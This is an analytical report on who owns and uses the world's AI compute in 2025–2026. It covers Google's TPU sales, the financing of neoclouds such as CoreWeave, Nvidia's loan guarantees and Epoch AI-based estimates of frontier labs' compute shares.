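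Forecasts disagree even more. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) describes output in the same range as Nvidia's. A survey of suppliers by the bank Mizuho points to more than 35 million TPUs in 2028, up from about 4.3 million in 2026. 龙's *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* compares that with Counterpoint Research's forecast of 15 million custom chips from all the hyperscalers combined and Wolfe Research's figure of 7 million TPUs. One market commentator wondered whether Mizuho's figure was an AI-generated extrapolation that nobody had checked. Growth in actual shipments is a much better guide than any of these forecasts.

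### TPU sales to other companies

Until 2026, Google kept its TPUs in its own data centers and let customers rent but not buy them, so every TPU added to the hyperscalers' share. SemiAnalysis told its clients in 2025 that Google would start selling complete systems and that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. That December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic had placed a $10 billion TPU order that Broadcom had announced without naming the buyer. On Broadcom's third-quarter earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan said the company had shipped TPUs "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" (transcript in Statementdog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*).

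Within two days in October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic's stock market filing showed about $400 billion of computing commitments that depend on TPUs, according to Parekh's *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (2026). Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, had told investors in September that its TPU sales business was twice the size of the nearest rival cloud company's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

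Only some of these deals reduce the five hyperscalers' share. It falls when Anthropic buys TPUs, but not when Anthropic rents them from Google Cloud or when Oracle or Meta buys them, since both companies are in the group. Google can't cut off access to chips it has sold by closing a customer's account, but it can still decide who gets the next batch.

An investment fund may also end up owning the chips. Broadcom has arranged for the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion is for one gigawatt that Anthropic is already installing. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports that Anthropic wants five gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another ten in 2028. If each gigawatt costs the same as the first, the 2027 chips alone would cost $175 billion,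 not far below Google's total capital spending for 2026. OpenAI has also designed its own chip with Broadcom and contracted to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027. Custom chips are therefore becoming a way for AI developers to acquire their own compute, as well as a reason for the hyperscalers' lead.

### When the hyperscalers' share falls

The hyperscalers' share of total compute falls only if their share of new compute is smaller than their share of the existing stock. The amount of new compute affects how fast their share changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

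The hyperscalers get new compute from two sources. Let n be Nvidia's part of all new compute, h the hyperscalers' part of Nvidia's sales, and c their part of everything else. Then:

s = h × n + c × (1 − n)

Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 gives S = 0.71, and Nvidia's latest quarter gives h = 0.56. If the hyperscalers get every chip that Nvidia doesn't make, then c = 1 and s = 1 − 0.44n, which is below 0.71 only when n is above about 0.66. The hyperscalers' share would therefore not fall as long as at least about a third of new compute came from chips other than Nvidia's and they owned all of those chips.

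The result is very sensitive to c. Setting s equal to S gives the tipping point for any value:

n = (c − S) ÷ (c − h)

If the hyperscalers get 90% of non-Nvidia chips (c = 0.9), their share of AI compute falls once Nvidia supplies more than 56% of new compute. If they get 80%, the threshold is 38%. If they get 71% or less, their share falls however much Nvidia supplies. Modest sales of TPUs to outsiders can therefore change whether the hyperscalers' share rises or falls.

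Two examples show how far the hyperscalers' share could move. Both start with 20 million H100e, roughly the world total at the end of 2025, of which the hyperscalers own 14.2 million. Both then add 40 million, which triples the total and would take about a year at recent growth rates.

In the first case, Nvidia supplies 70% of the new compute and the hyperscalers get 90% of the non-Nvidia compute. Overall, they receive 66% of the new compute, or 26.5 million H100e, and their share of total compute falls to about 68%. In the second case, Nvidia supplies half of the new compute and the hyperscalers get all of the non-Nvidia compute. They receive 78% overall, or 31.2 million H100e, and their share of total compute rises to about 76%.

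### Which case is closer

Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, and Google's and Amazon's chips made up most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Nvidia's share of new compute, which is what matters here, has probably shrunk since then.

Nvidia's data center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, the closest match to Broadcom's third financial quarter, which ended around the start of August. Epoch AI finds that chips, as opposed to networking, usually make up 80% to 85% of this revenue. If the share was 80% and Nvidia sold only B300s at the middle of the price range, it sold about 1.6 million chips, or 4.1 million H100e. The Google TPUs that Broadcom supplied add 2 million H100e. If all other designers, including Amazon, AMD and Huawei, supplied a tenth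 of the total, buyers added about 6.8 million H100e that quarter, about 60% from Nvidia and 30% from Google's TPUs.

The same method gives Nvidia about 70% in the previous quarter, when TPU shipments were half as large. A ten-point shift in three months is large, and part of it may reflect the timing of deliveries. The estimate is also rough. If You's figure refers to the calendar quarter, it is better compared with Nvidia's larger sales in late summer, which gives an n of about 0.63. A faster growth rate would also imply a higher n. Liang's figures imply a total of about 44 million H100e in July, which would mean that buyers were adding at least 10 million a quarter, with TPUs making up a fifth or less and Nvidia perhaps 70%. A reasonable range for n is 0.55 to 0.7.

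c was never quite 1, because Huawei's chips go to Chinese companies. If the hyperscalers got two-thirds of the chips that neither Nvidia nor Google designs and kept every TPU, c would be about 0.92. If a quarter of the TPUs went to Anthropic or other outsiders instead, c would be about 0.73. Broadcom does not publish the split, but "high volume" suggests that outsiders get more than a few percent.

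| Case | n | c | Hyperscalers' share of new compute | Their share after the stock triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia supplies most new compute | 0.70 | 0.90 | 66% | 68% |
| Custom chips supply half | 0.50 | 1.00 | 78% | 76% |
| Mid-2026 estimate, no TPUs sold to outsiders | 0.60 | 0.92 | 70% | 71% |
| Mid-2026 estimate, a quarter of TPUs sold to outsiders | 0.60 | 0.73 | 63% | 66% |

The evidence from 2026 is closer to the first case. The five companies' share was probably falling slowly by the middle of the year, and is likely to be between 66% and 71% once the stock has tripled. It would rise to 76% only if Google kept nearly all its TPUs while custom chips took a much larger part of the market, which is unlikely given Google's sales to Anthropic.

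Using revenue instead of compute would give a misleading value for n. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Compared with Nvidia's $89.0 billion, that would give Nvidia 84% of the two companies' combined sales and suggest that the hyperscalers' share is falling rapidly. Most of the gap between 84% and 60% is due to the low price of TPUs.

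The same problem affects h, because the 56% is a share of revenue and hyperscalers pay less per chip. A 10% discount would raise h to about 0.59 and would raise the final share by about one percentage point.

The two sources group companies differently, which has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's 71% covers only five companies, while Nvidia's Hyperscale group also includes others, among them the large unnamed buyer that Nvidia moved into it in 2026. If the five companies alone make up only 50% of Nvidia's sales, their final share would be about two points lower than the table shows. The unnamed buyer's purchases would then reduce the top-five share, even though that buyer is probably one of the world's largest owners itself. A fall in the top-five share could therefore partly reflect the growth of a sixth very large owner.

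H100-equivalents may also understate the value of newer chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times, because memory and the links between chips also improved. Companies that bought more of their chips recently would therefore hold a larger share of useful capacity than of H100-equivalents. These companies probably include outside buyers of Nvidia's chips, whose purchases have grown fastest, and Google, which bought many of its TPUs in 2026.

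## Neoclouds: companies that specialize in renting out AI chips

By mid-2026 the five hyperscalers were probably getting too little of the world's new AI compute to keep their 71% share, and neoclouds were among the main buyers of the rest. Neoclouds usually buy chips with borrowed money and rent them out for years at a time. Their biggest customers are often hyperscalers, so their growth can spread ownership of chips to more companies without letting many more companies use them.

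### How a neocloud comes to own chips

The process usually begins when a company such as Microsoft or Meta agrees to rent a fixed amount of capacity for several years under a "take-or-pay" contract, meaning it pays whether or not it uses the chips. CoreWeave's contracts average about five years, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. These contracts brought in 98% of its revenue in 2025, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, a wiki that quotes the company's filings at length. The rest came from customers who pay by the hour. Many long-term customers also pay part of the price in advance.

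The neocloud then borrows against the contract. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to hold the chips, and the subsidiary takes out a delayed-draw term loan, which it can draw in stages as it buys equipment. The cost of the servers limits how much it can borrow. The lenders get a claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all its assets. Customers' deposits go first to running costs, fees and debt payments, and CoreWeave can use only what is left.

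These loans have become much cheaper. CoreWeave's first one, from 2023, had an effective interest rate of 15%, and its second, from 2024, about 10%. In March 2026 it borrowed $8.5 billion at a fixed rate of around 5.9%, with an investment-grade credit rating. Lenders are presumably reassured that some of the customers are among the richest companies in the world.

CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs because its customer contracts require them. It buys them inside servers from manufacturers, some of which also lend it the money for the purchase. It owed manufacturers $3.8 billion at the end of 2025. A neocloud generally can't charge a customer for capacity it hasn't delivered, so it depends on getting chips from Nvidia on time.

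The servers also need a building with power and cooling. CoreWeave rents most of its data center space and warns investors that it does not control how the landlords run these sites. In November 2025 it announced delays at several data centers supplied by one landlord. CoreWeave has only recently begun to develop its own data centers, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

A neocloud's rental income has to cover its loans, its buildings, electricity and the falling value of its chips. In 2025 CoreWeave earned about 34 cents of revenue per dollar of the average value of the computing equipment it held. Suppose a neocloud with the same ratio buys $1 billion of equipment, using $800 million borrowed at 9%. In the first year it collects $340 million and pays $72 million in interest. If the equipment lasts six years, it loses $167 million of value a year, which leaves $101 million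 for electricity, buildings, staff and profit. If the equipment lasts four years, it loses $250 million a year, which leaves $18 million.

CoreWeave assumes in its accounts that its chips will last six years, a figure it raised from five in 2023. Nebius, a rival based in Amsterdam, assumes four for the same kind of hardware. The assumption determines whether the business looks profitable, though it doesn't change how much cash comes in. A five-year contract doesn't cover a six-year life, so it also matters who will rent the chips after the first contract ends.

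Recent rental prices support CoreWeave's assumption. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company's older chips, from the H100's generation and the one before, rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. These figures come from management's comments on an earnings call and reflect a severe shortage, so they are weak evidence of what a five-year-old chip will earn once supply catches up.

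### CoreWeave's finances in late 2026

CoreWeave publishes more about itself than any other neocloud. In the table below, "backlog" means revenue that customers have committed to by contract but CoreWeave has not yet earned.

| | 2025 (full year or year-end) | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.1 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Interest | $1.15 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Net loss | $1.2 billion | $0.71 billion |
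| Backlog | $66.8 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Debt | $21.4 billion | $46.9 billion |
| Running power | over 850 MW | over 1,700 MW |
| Contracted power | about 3,100 MW | over 4,600 MW |

CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter was 168% higher than a year earlier. The company made an operating profit of $207 million after three quarters of operating losses, but its net interest expense was four times that amount. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) also reports that the company plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year, nearly three times the revenue it expects.

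CoreWeave's backlog equals about nine years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Since the average contract lasts about five years, much of the backlog must depend on data centers that aren't running yet. The company signed contracts for more than 900 megawatts of power during the quarter and switched on about 200 megawatts. It raised its revenue and profit forecasts but left its year-end target for running power at 1,850 megawatts, so the higher forecasts came from higher prices and a different mix of contracts.

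CoreWeave's operations brought in $2.0 billion of cash, while equipment cost $9.4 billion. The $2.0 billion depended on customers' advance payments, which exceeded the revenue CoreWeave recognized from earlier advances by $2.1 billion. The company expected another $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the following three months. This money is probably cheaper for CoreWeave than debt, which costs it 7.9% a year on average, but it makes the company more dependent on the few customers that can afford to pay years ahead.

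Investors had become nervous by then. In one week of October, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now rents out AI chips, fell by 15% to 20%, and yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh. In November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured debt (debt not backed by specific assets) for now. One analyst called the company "a structurally challenged business", according to Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

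### How much compute neoclouds have

Contracted power is a poor guide to how many chips a neocloud owns, because it includes sites that may not open for years. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for CoreWeave was about 920 H100e per running megawatt. At that ratio, 1,700 megawatts would power roughly 1.6 million H100e. The true figure is probably higher, since newer chips do more calculations per watt.

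That would still be about 3.6% of the 44 million H100e that Liang's figures imply for the world in July 2026, compared with 3.9% at the end of 2025. CoreWeave doubled its running power in nine months, but its share of the world's compute stayed roughly the same. If neoclouds as a group are gaining share, other neoclouds must account for most of the gain.

The rivals Nebius, IREN and Nscale are harder to measure because their headline capacity is several times what customers could use. Nebius said in late 2025 that it expected to have more than 2,500 megawatts under contract by the end of 2026, but only 800 to 1,000 connected to power. IREN had secured about 3,000 megawatts of grid power, but the 140,000 GPUs it planned to have by the same date would use a small part of that. Nscale's campus at Narvik was still unfinished in July 2026.

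Lambda and Crusoe have published nothing comparable to CoreWeave's accounts. Crusoe also builds data centers for other companies, including the Abilene campus, where Oracle owns the chips. Adding Crusoe's construction projects to Oracle's chips would count the same compute twice.

### Who uses the chips

Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported when CoreWeave filed to go public. Microsoft's share rose to 67% in 2025, and no other customer reached 10% that year. If CoreWeave's operating chips were counted under the companies that rent them directly, about 520,000 H100e would move to Microsoft, and the five hyperscalers' share of the world total at the end of 2025 would rise from 71% to about 74%. This calculation assumes that Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's chips matches its share of CoreWeave's revenue.

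New contracts are reducing CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft. At the start of 2025, one customer accounted for 85% of its backlog, and by the end of the year no customer accounted for more than 35%. But most of the change comes from a few other large companies. OpenAI agreed to pay up to $11.9 billion in March 2025 and up to another $6.5 billion in September, and Meta agreed to pay up to $14.2 billion. These three commitments equal about half of the year-end backlog. CoreWeave expects to keep relying on a limited number of top customers.

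Nebius has done the same. In September 2025 it announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion through 2031, with an option to raise that to $19.4 billion. Two months later it announced a contract with Meta worth about $3 billion over five years, and said it would have sold Meta more if it had had the capacity. Microsoft also signed a $9.7 billion contract with IREN that November.

The neocloud keeps some control because it runs the machines, or employs the people who do, and could disconnect a customer. CoreWeave's monitoring software tracks the chips, network and storage, and records who has logged in. But its customers run their software directly on the hardware, without the layer that cloud companies often use to divide a machine, and separate processors isolate each customer's work. CoreWeave can see that a cluster is busy more easily than it can tell what model is running on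 it.

CoreWeave's lenders and customers also limit what it can do as owner. The loan terms restrict its subsidiaries' ability to sell assets, take on more debt or merge. The customers choose the brand of chip and reserve the capacity for years. CoreWeave couldn't easily move 100,000 chips from Microsoft to a university, for instance.

More governments are gaining legal jurisdiction over neoclouds' chips. More than 1,300 megawatts of CoreWeave's contracted power is outside the United States, including sites in India, Indonesia and Spain. Once these sites open, the host countries will have jurisdiction over the chips there. The United States would still have jurisdiction over CoreWeave as an American company, and often over the customer as well. Nebius, Nscale and IREN have their headquarters in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia, so American jurisdiction over their chips may depend mainly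 on their having a customer such as Microsoft.

Neoclouds therefore spread out the ownership of chips more than their use. This matters most when a government needs to act quickly. An order to Microsoft could stop a particular model on chips owned by several neoclouds. But to inspect the machines, the government would need the cooperation of each neocloud and perhaps each landlord.

### Nvidia as supplier, shareholder and guarantor

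Nvidia has good reason to help neoclouds grow. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) points out that Nvidia's largest customers are designing chips to replace its own, while neoclouds design none. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia owned close to 13% of CoreWeave in August 2026. It had bought $2 billion of the company's shares that January.

A shareholding of this kind helps a neocloud borrow, because lenders rarely finance the full cost of a project and money from selling shares can cover the rest. Nvidia also promises some landlords that it will pay the rent if a neocloud can't, and agrees to buy computing capacity from some projects. Both promises reassure lenders that a data center will have income.

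The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for its smaller customers. The total is made up of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments that Nvidia had disclosed by its July quarter, plus more than $7 billion invested in AI cloud companies. The investments are small next to the $47.5 billion that customers outside Nvidia's Hyperscale group spent on its data center products in a single quarter, so Nvidia is not simply paying for its own sales. Its promises to landlords and lenders matter more because they let neoclouds borrow much larger sums from others.

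Much of this support is for OpenAI's projects. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees had a ceiling of $118 billion by October 25, 2026, of which up to $105 billion was tied to data center construction connected with OpenAI. That leaves about $13 billion for all its other partners. The ceiling is lower than the $164.5 billion from July at least partly because it excludes promises to buy capacity. Nvidia had not yet paid anything under the guarantees, which take effect gradually as construction proceeds.

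In return for Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee, OpenAI agreed to use only Nvidia equipment at the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way. A developer without other backers therefore can't use the guarantee to get a project started.

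Tunguz argues that Nvidia is making a mistake by tightening its terms, because selling less to neoclouds would make it more dependent on hyperscalers. As evidence, he cites a drop in what he calls the neocloud share of Nvidia's data center revenue, from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter. This is weak evidence that Nvidia is squeezing neoclouds. The drop is small and covers only one quarter, the category also includes ordinary businesses and national projects, and its spending still rose by about 18%, from roughly $40 billion to $47.5 billion.

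Other lenders may also fill the gap. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If investment firms provide most of that money, Nvidia can be more selective about its own guarantees without necessarily cutting off its smaller customers.

Nvidia's role makes control of the chips less spread out than ownership. Nvidia can influence which neoclouds get the newest chips and which can borrow enough to pay for them, though it can't switch off a CoreWeave data center or run the company with its 13% stake. A government could ask Nvidia to make meeting a security standard a condition of financing for neoclouds, and Nvidia could use the same leverage to keep out a competitor's chips.

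### A lasting second tier or overflow capacity

Optimists expect neoclouds to be a permanent second tier of cloud companies. CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud, and the number of customers that have committed at least $1 million grew by about 150% in 2025. It has also been able to raise prices, by around 25% in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. AI developers that sign directly with a neocloud also avoid relying entirely on Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which sell their own AI models.

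Skeptics see neoclouds as overflow capacity that hyperscalers rent because they can't build fast enough themselves. On this view, a company like Microsoft gets chips quickly without taking on the debt, and can let the contract lapse when its own data centers are ready. CoreWeave lists among its risks that customers may develop their own infrastructure. Microsoft's decisions to pull back from two Nscale projects fit this view, although one of the sites could not get power in time.

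Skeptics and optimists would both expect high prices and a long backlog during a shortage, so this evidence doesn't settle the question. CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft for 67% of its revenue fits the skeptics' account better, though its newer contracts with OpenAI fit the optimists' account. Its finances favor the skeptics for now. The company's forecasts imply adjusted operating income of at most $847 million in the fourth quarter and interest of at least $1.05 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. To close that gap, CoreWeave needs continued growth, cheaper debt or consistently high prices.

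Contract renewals will be better evidence of whether neoclouds have become independent suppliers. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave expected to earn 43% of its contracted revenue within two years and another 38% in the two years after that, so many of its current contracts will run down around the end of the decade. If a wide range of businesses then rent the chips at decent prices, neoclouds will have become independent suppliers. If Microsoft and Meta leave and nobody replaces them, the older chips may not earn enough to repay the remaining debt.

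Short-term contracts are an earlier sign. CoreWeave said they improved its profit margin in the third quarter, and it has arranged a $2.6 billion loan for chips on shorter contracts. These contracts could let smaller developers rent chips that would otherwise go to a hyperscaler for five years. They would also expose the neocloud sooner to a fall in prices. CoreWeave hasn't disclosed how much of its revenue comes from them.

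### What happens to the chips if a neocloud fails

If CoreWeave stopped paying one of its chip-backed loans, the lenders could take over the subsidiary that borrowed the money, along with its chips and the income from its customer contract. They could then hire another company to run the equipment or sell the whole subsidiary. The customer might notice little change if the landlord kept the building open and someone kept the machines working.

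The separate subsidiaries protect lenders from trouble elsewhere in CoreWeave, but they give the company much less protection if a subsidiary gets into trouble. The parent company has unconditionally guaranteed the main chip-backed loans outstanding at the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, lenders could pursue the parent for $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt. One failed contract could therefore endanger the whole company and leave different lenders claiming different groups of chips.

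IREN went through a smaller version of this in 2022, when it was a bitcoin miner called Iris Energy. Two of its subsidiaries owed about $104 million on mining machines that the company valued at $65 million to $70 million. Unlike CoreWeave, the parent had not guaranteed the loans. It let the subsidiaries default and switched off the machines, and a Canadian court later appointed a receiver for the subsidiaries. Lenders to a neocloud would have more reason to keep the equipment running, because AI chips have many possible users while mining machines can only mine.

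A data center can keep running through its owner's bankruptcy. Core Scientific, another bitcoin miner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, kept operating, and emerged in January 2024. It then became one of CoreWeave's main landlords. CoreWeave tried to buy it for about $9 billion in 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer.

A supplier may also step in before a neocloud defaults. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reported in October that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud that had failed to list its shares on the stock market. A rescue like this would keep the neocloud in business as a separate owner of AI chips but make it more dependent on Nvidia.

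If a neocloud failed, the effect on concentration would depend on who bought its chips. If one hyperscaler bought CoreWeave's entire fleet, the top-five share would rise by three or four percentage points. OpenAI or Anthropic might buy the clusters they already rent. Lenders could also break up the older clusters and sell the servers to many small buyers, which would make the chips much harder to locate.

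Several neoclouds could get into trouble at once, because they share customers, lenders and a supplier. Three of their share prices fell in the same week of October, which suggests that investors think they face similar risks. The Bank of England's concern about AI debt matters for ownership because a wider credit shock could force many neoclouds to sell when few companies had the cash to buy. The hyperscalers would be better placed to buy than most, despite their shrinking cash flow. Until the sales went through, a government trying to restrict a cluster might have to deal with a bankruptcy court and several groups of lenders as well as the company running it.

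## How much compute the leading AI developers use and own

In 2026, ownership of AI chips was probably spreading slowly to more companies while their use was becoming more concentrated. Both can happen at once because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. For example, if SpaceX and CoreWeave buy more chips to rent to Anthropic, the hyperscalers own a smaller share of the world's compute, but Anthropic uses a larger share.

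### Estimates for five frontier labs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs had available for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The table gives the median estimates in millions of H100e. The 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceXAI is SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI.

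| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and guesses about how Google divides them |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and guesses about how Meta divides them |
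| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Data on its two main sites |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.13 | | |

The five labs used about 31% of the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. A year earlier, they used roughly 22% of a world total about a third as large. The size of the increase in their share is uncertain because DeepMind's figure for 2024 could be anywhere from 0.2 million to 0.8 million H100e. The evidence is better for OpenAI, whose compute grew about 4.5 times in 2025 while the world total tripled.

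Nvidia's annual report also suggests that one very large user rents compute from many owners. Nvidia said that "one AI research and deployment company" had generated a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

### How Epoch AI reached the figures

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that has published its total capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts power into compute as it did for CoreWeave, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but is 2.5 times as fast. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e with the older chips or 1,210 H100e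 with the newer ones, which is why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use.

Epoch AI checked its power-based estimate against OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion. At typical rental prices, that bill would pay for 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from the power figures. The two methods agree less well for 2024, giving about 0.51 million from the bill and 0.38 million from the power figures.

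The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have had reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. It also assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newest. The average comes to 865 H100e per megawatt:

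1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's spending does not fit this figure well. Its 2025 cloud bill was reportedly $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap.

For DeepMind and Meta's lab, Epoch AI takes the chips their parent companies own, subtracts those that were probably not yet running, and estimates the lab's share of the rest. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation. Its finance chief has said that around half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but the true share could easily be a third or two-thirds. It similarly guesses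 that Meta's lab got about half of the company's running chips.

SpaceXAI's compute is easier to measure because almost all of it was at two sites in Memphis. SpaceX has disclosed chip counts for Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2, which add up to 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds a small allowance for rented and other capacity.

### Where the rest of the compute went

Not all of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were running, and the five labs used 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the labs' share would be around 47%, after allowing for Google and Meta also having fewer chips in operation. The five labs would have used more than half of the running compute only if installation was slow and several of the estimates in the table are too low.

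Advertising and social media used a large part of the rest. Meta chooses posts and advertisements for Instagram users with large neural networks, which probably took up about half of its AI chips. Google has similar systems for its advertising business. According to Epoch AI, other likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics.

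Some of the remaining compute also ran the leading labs' models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and the chips it used for this may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI does not count these chips as OpenAI's because OpenAI did not pay for them and could not switch them to research. It does count the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which pays for them.

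Compute use looks more concentrated when whole companies are counted instead of labs. On Epoch AI's median figures, Google used about 2.3 million H100e for its own products and models, and Meta used about 1.8 million. Together with OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, they used roughly 48% of the compute in operation, assuming installation takes one quarter. Use was still less concentrated than ownership, since five companies owned 71%.

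### Could two labs use most of the world's compute?

In a May 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. He then asked what would happen if their compute quadrupled every year while the world total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year:

share after t years = starting share × (4 ÷ 3)^t

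Starting from 20% of the world's compute, the two labs would reach about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. You calls this a naive illustration. It assumes that the labs keep outgrowing the industry by the same margin, that their revenue or investors can pay for that growth, and that owners will rent them chips now committed to other customers. The formula would also put the two labs' share above 100% before the end of the sixth year.

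Spending data from 2026 support a slightly smaller gap. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). The average, weighted by 2025 spending, is about 3.3-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the world's computing capacity in the latest year. If the labs' compute grew in line with their spending, their share would rise by about 27% a year instead of 33%.

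| Starting share | Yearly growth in share | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 84% |
| 15% | 33% | 31% | 63% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 66% |
| 15% | 27% | 27% | 49% |

A rapid rise over the next two years or so is therefore plausible under any of these assumptions, but the five-year figures vary too much to use as a forecast.

Spending is also an imperfect guide to compute. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a lab's compute should grow faster than its spending. But rental prices rose in 2026. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5 billion of short-term commitments at much higher prices than multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Some of the growth in its spending therefore went to higher prices rather than more compute.

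Money does not seem to be the immediate constraint, at least for Anthropic, judging by the company's expansion so far (Hutcheson, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026). Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). By November it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute, and expected to incur about half by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). In September, Parekh had put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

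These contracts could end the trend if demand for Anthropic's models fell, because Anthropic would have to stop expanding or find other companies to take over its capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its compute for years, even though its own customers can leave at any time.

The supply of chips sets another limit. Once the two labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can't grow much faster than the total. You calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep the labs' compute growing fourfold a year. Spending is already near $1 trillion a year, so he thinks this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. The labs' share could therefore level off well below 80%, even if they remain the fastest-growing customers.

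### When a lab becomes a landlord

xAI built the Colossus data centers to train its own model, Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

SpaceX had a technical reason to rent out Colossus 1. The site's several types of chip worked poorly together, and SpaceX struggled with delays when connecting the site to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A cluster poorly suited to one large training run can still be useful to a company with many smaller jobs and millions of users to serve.

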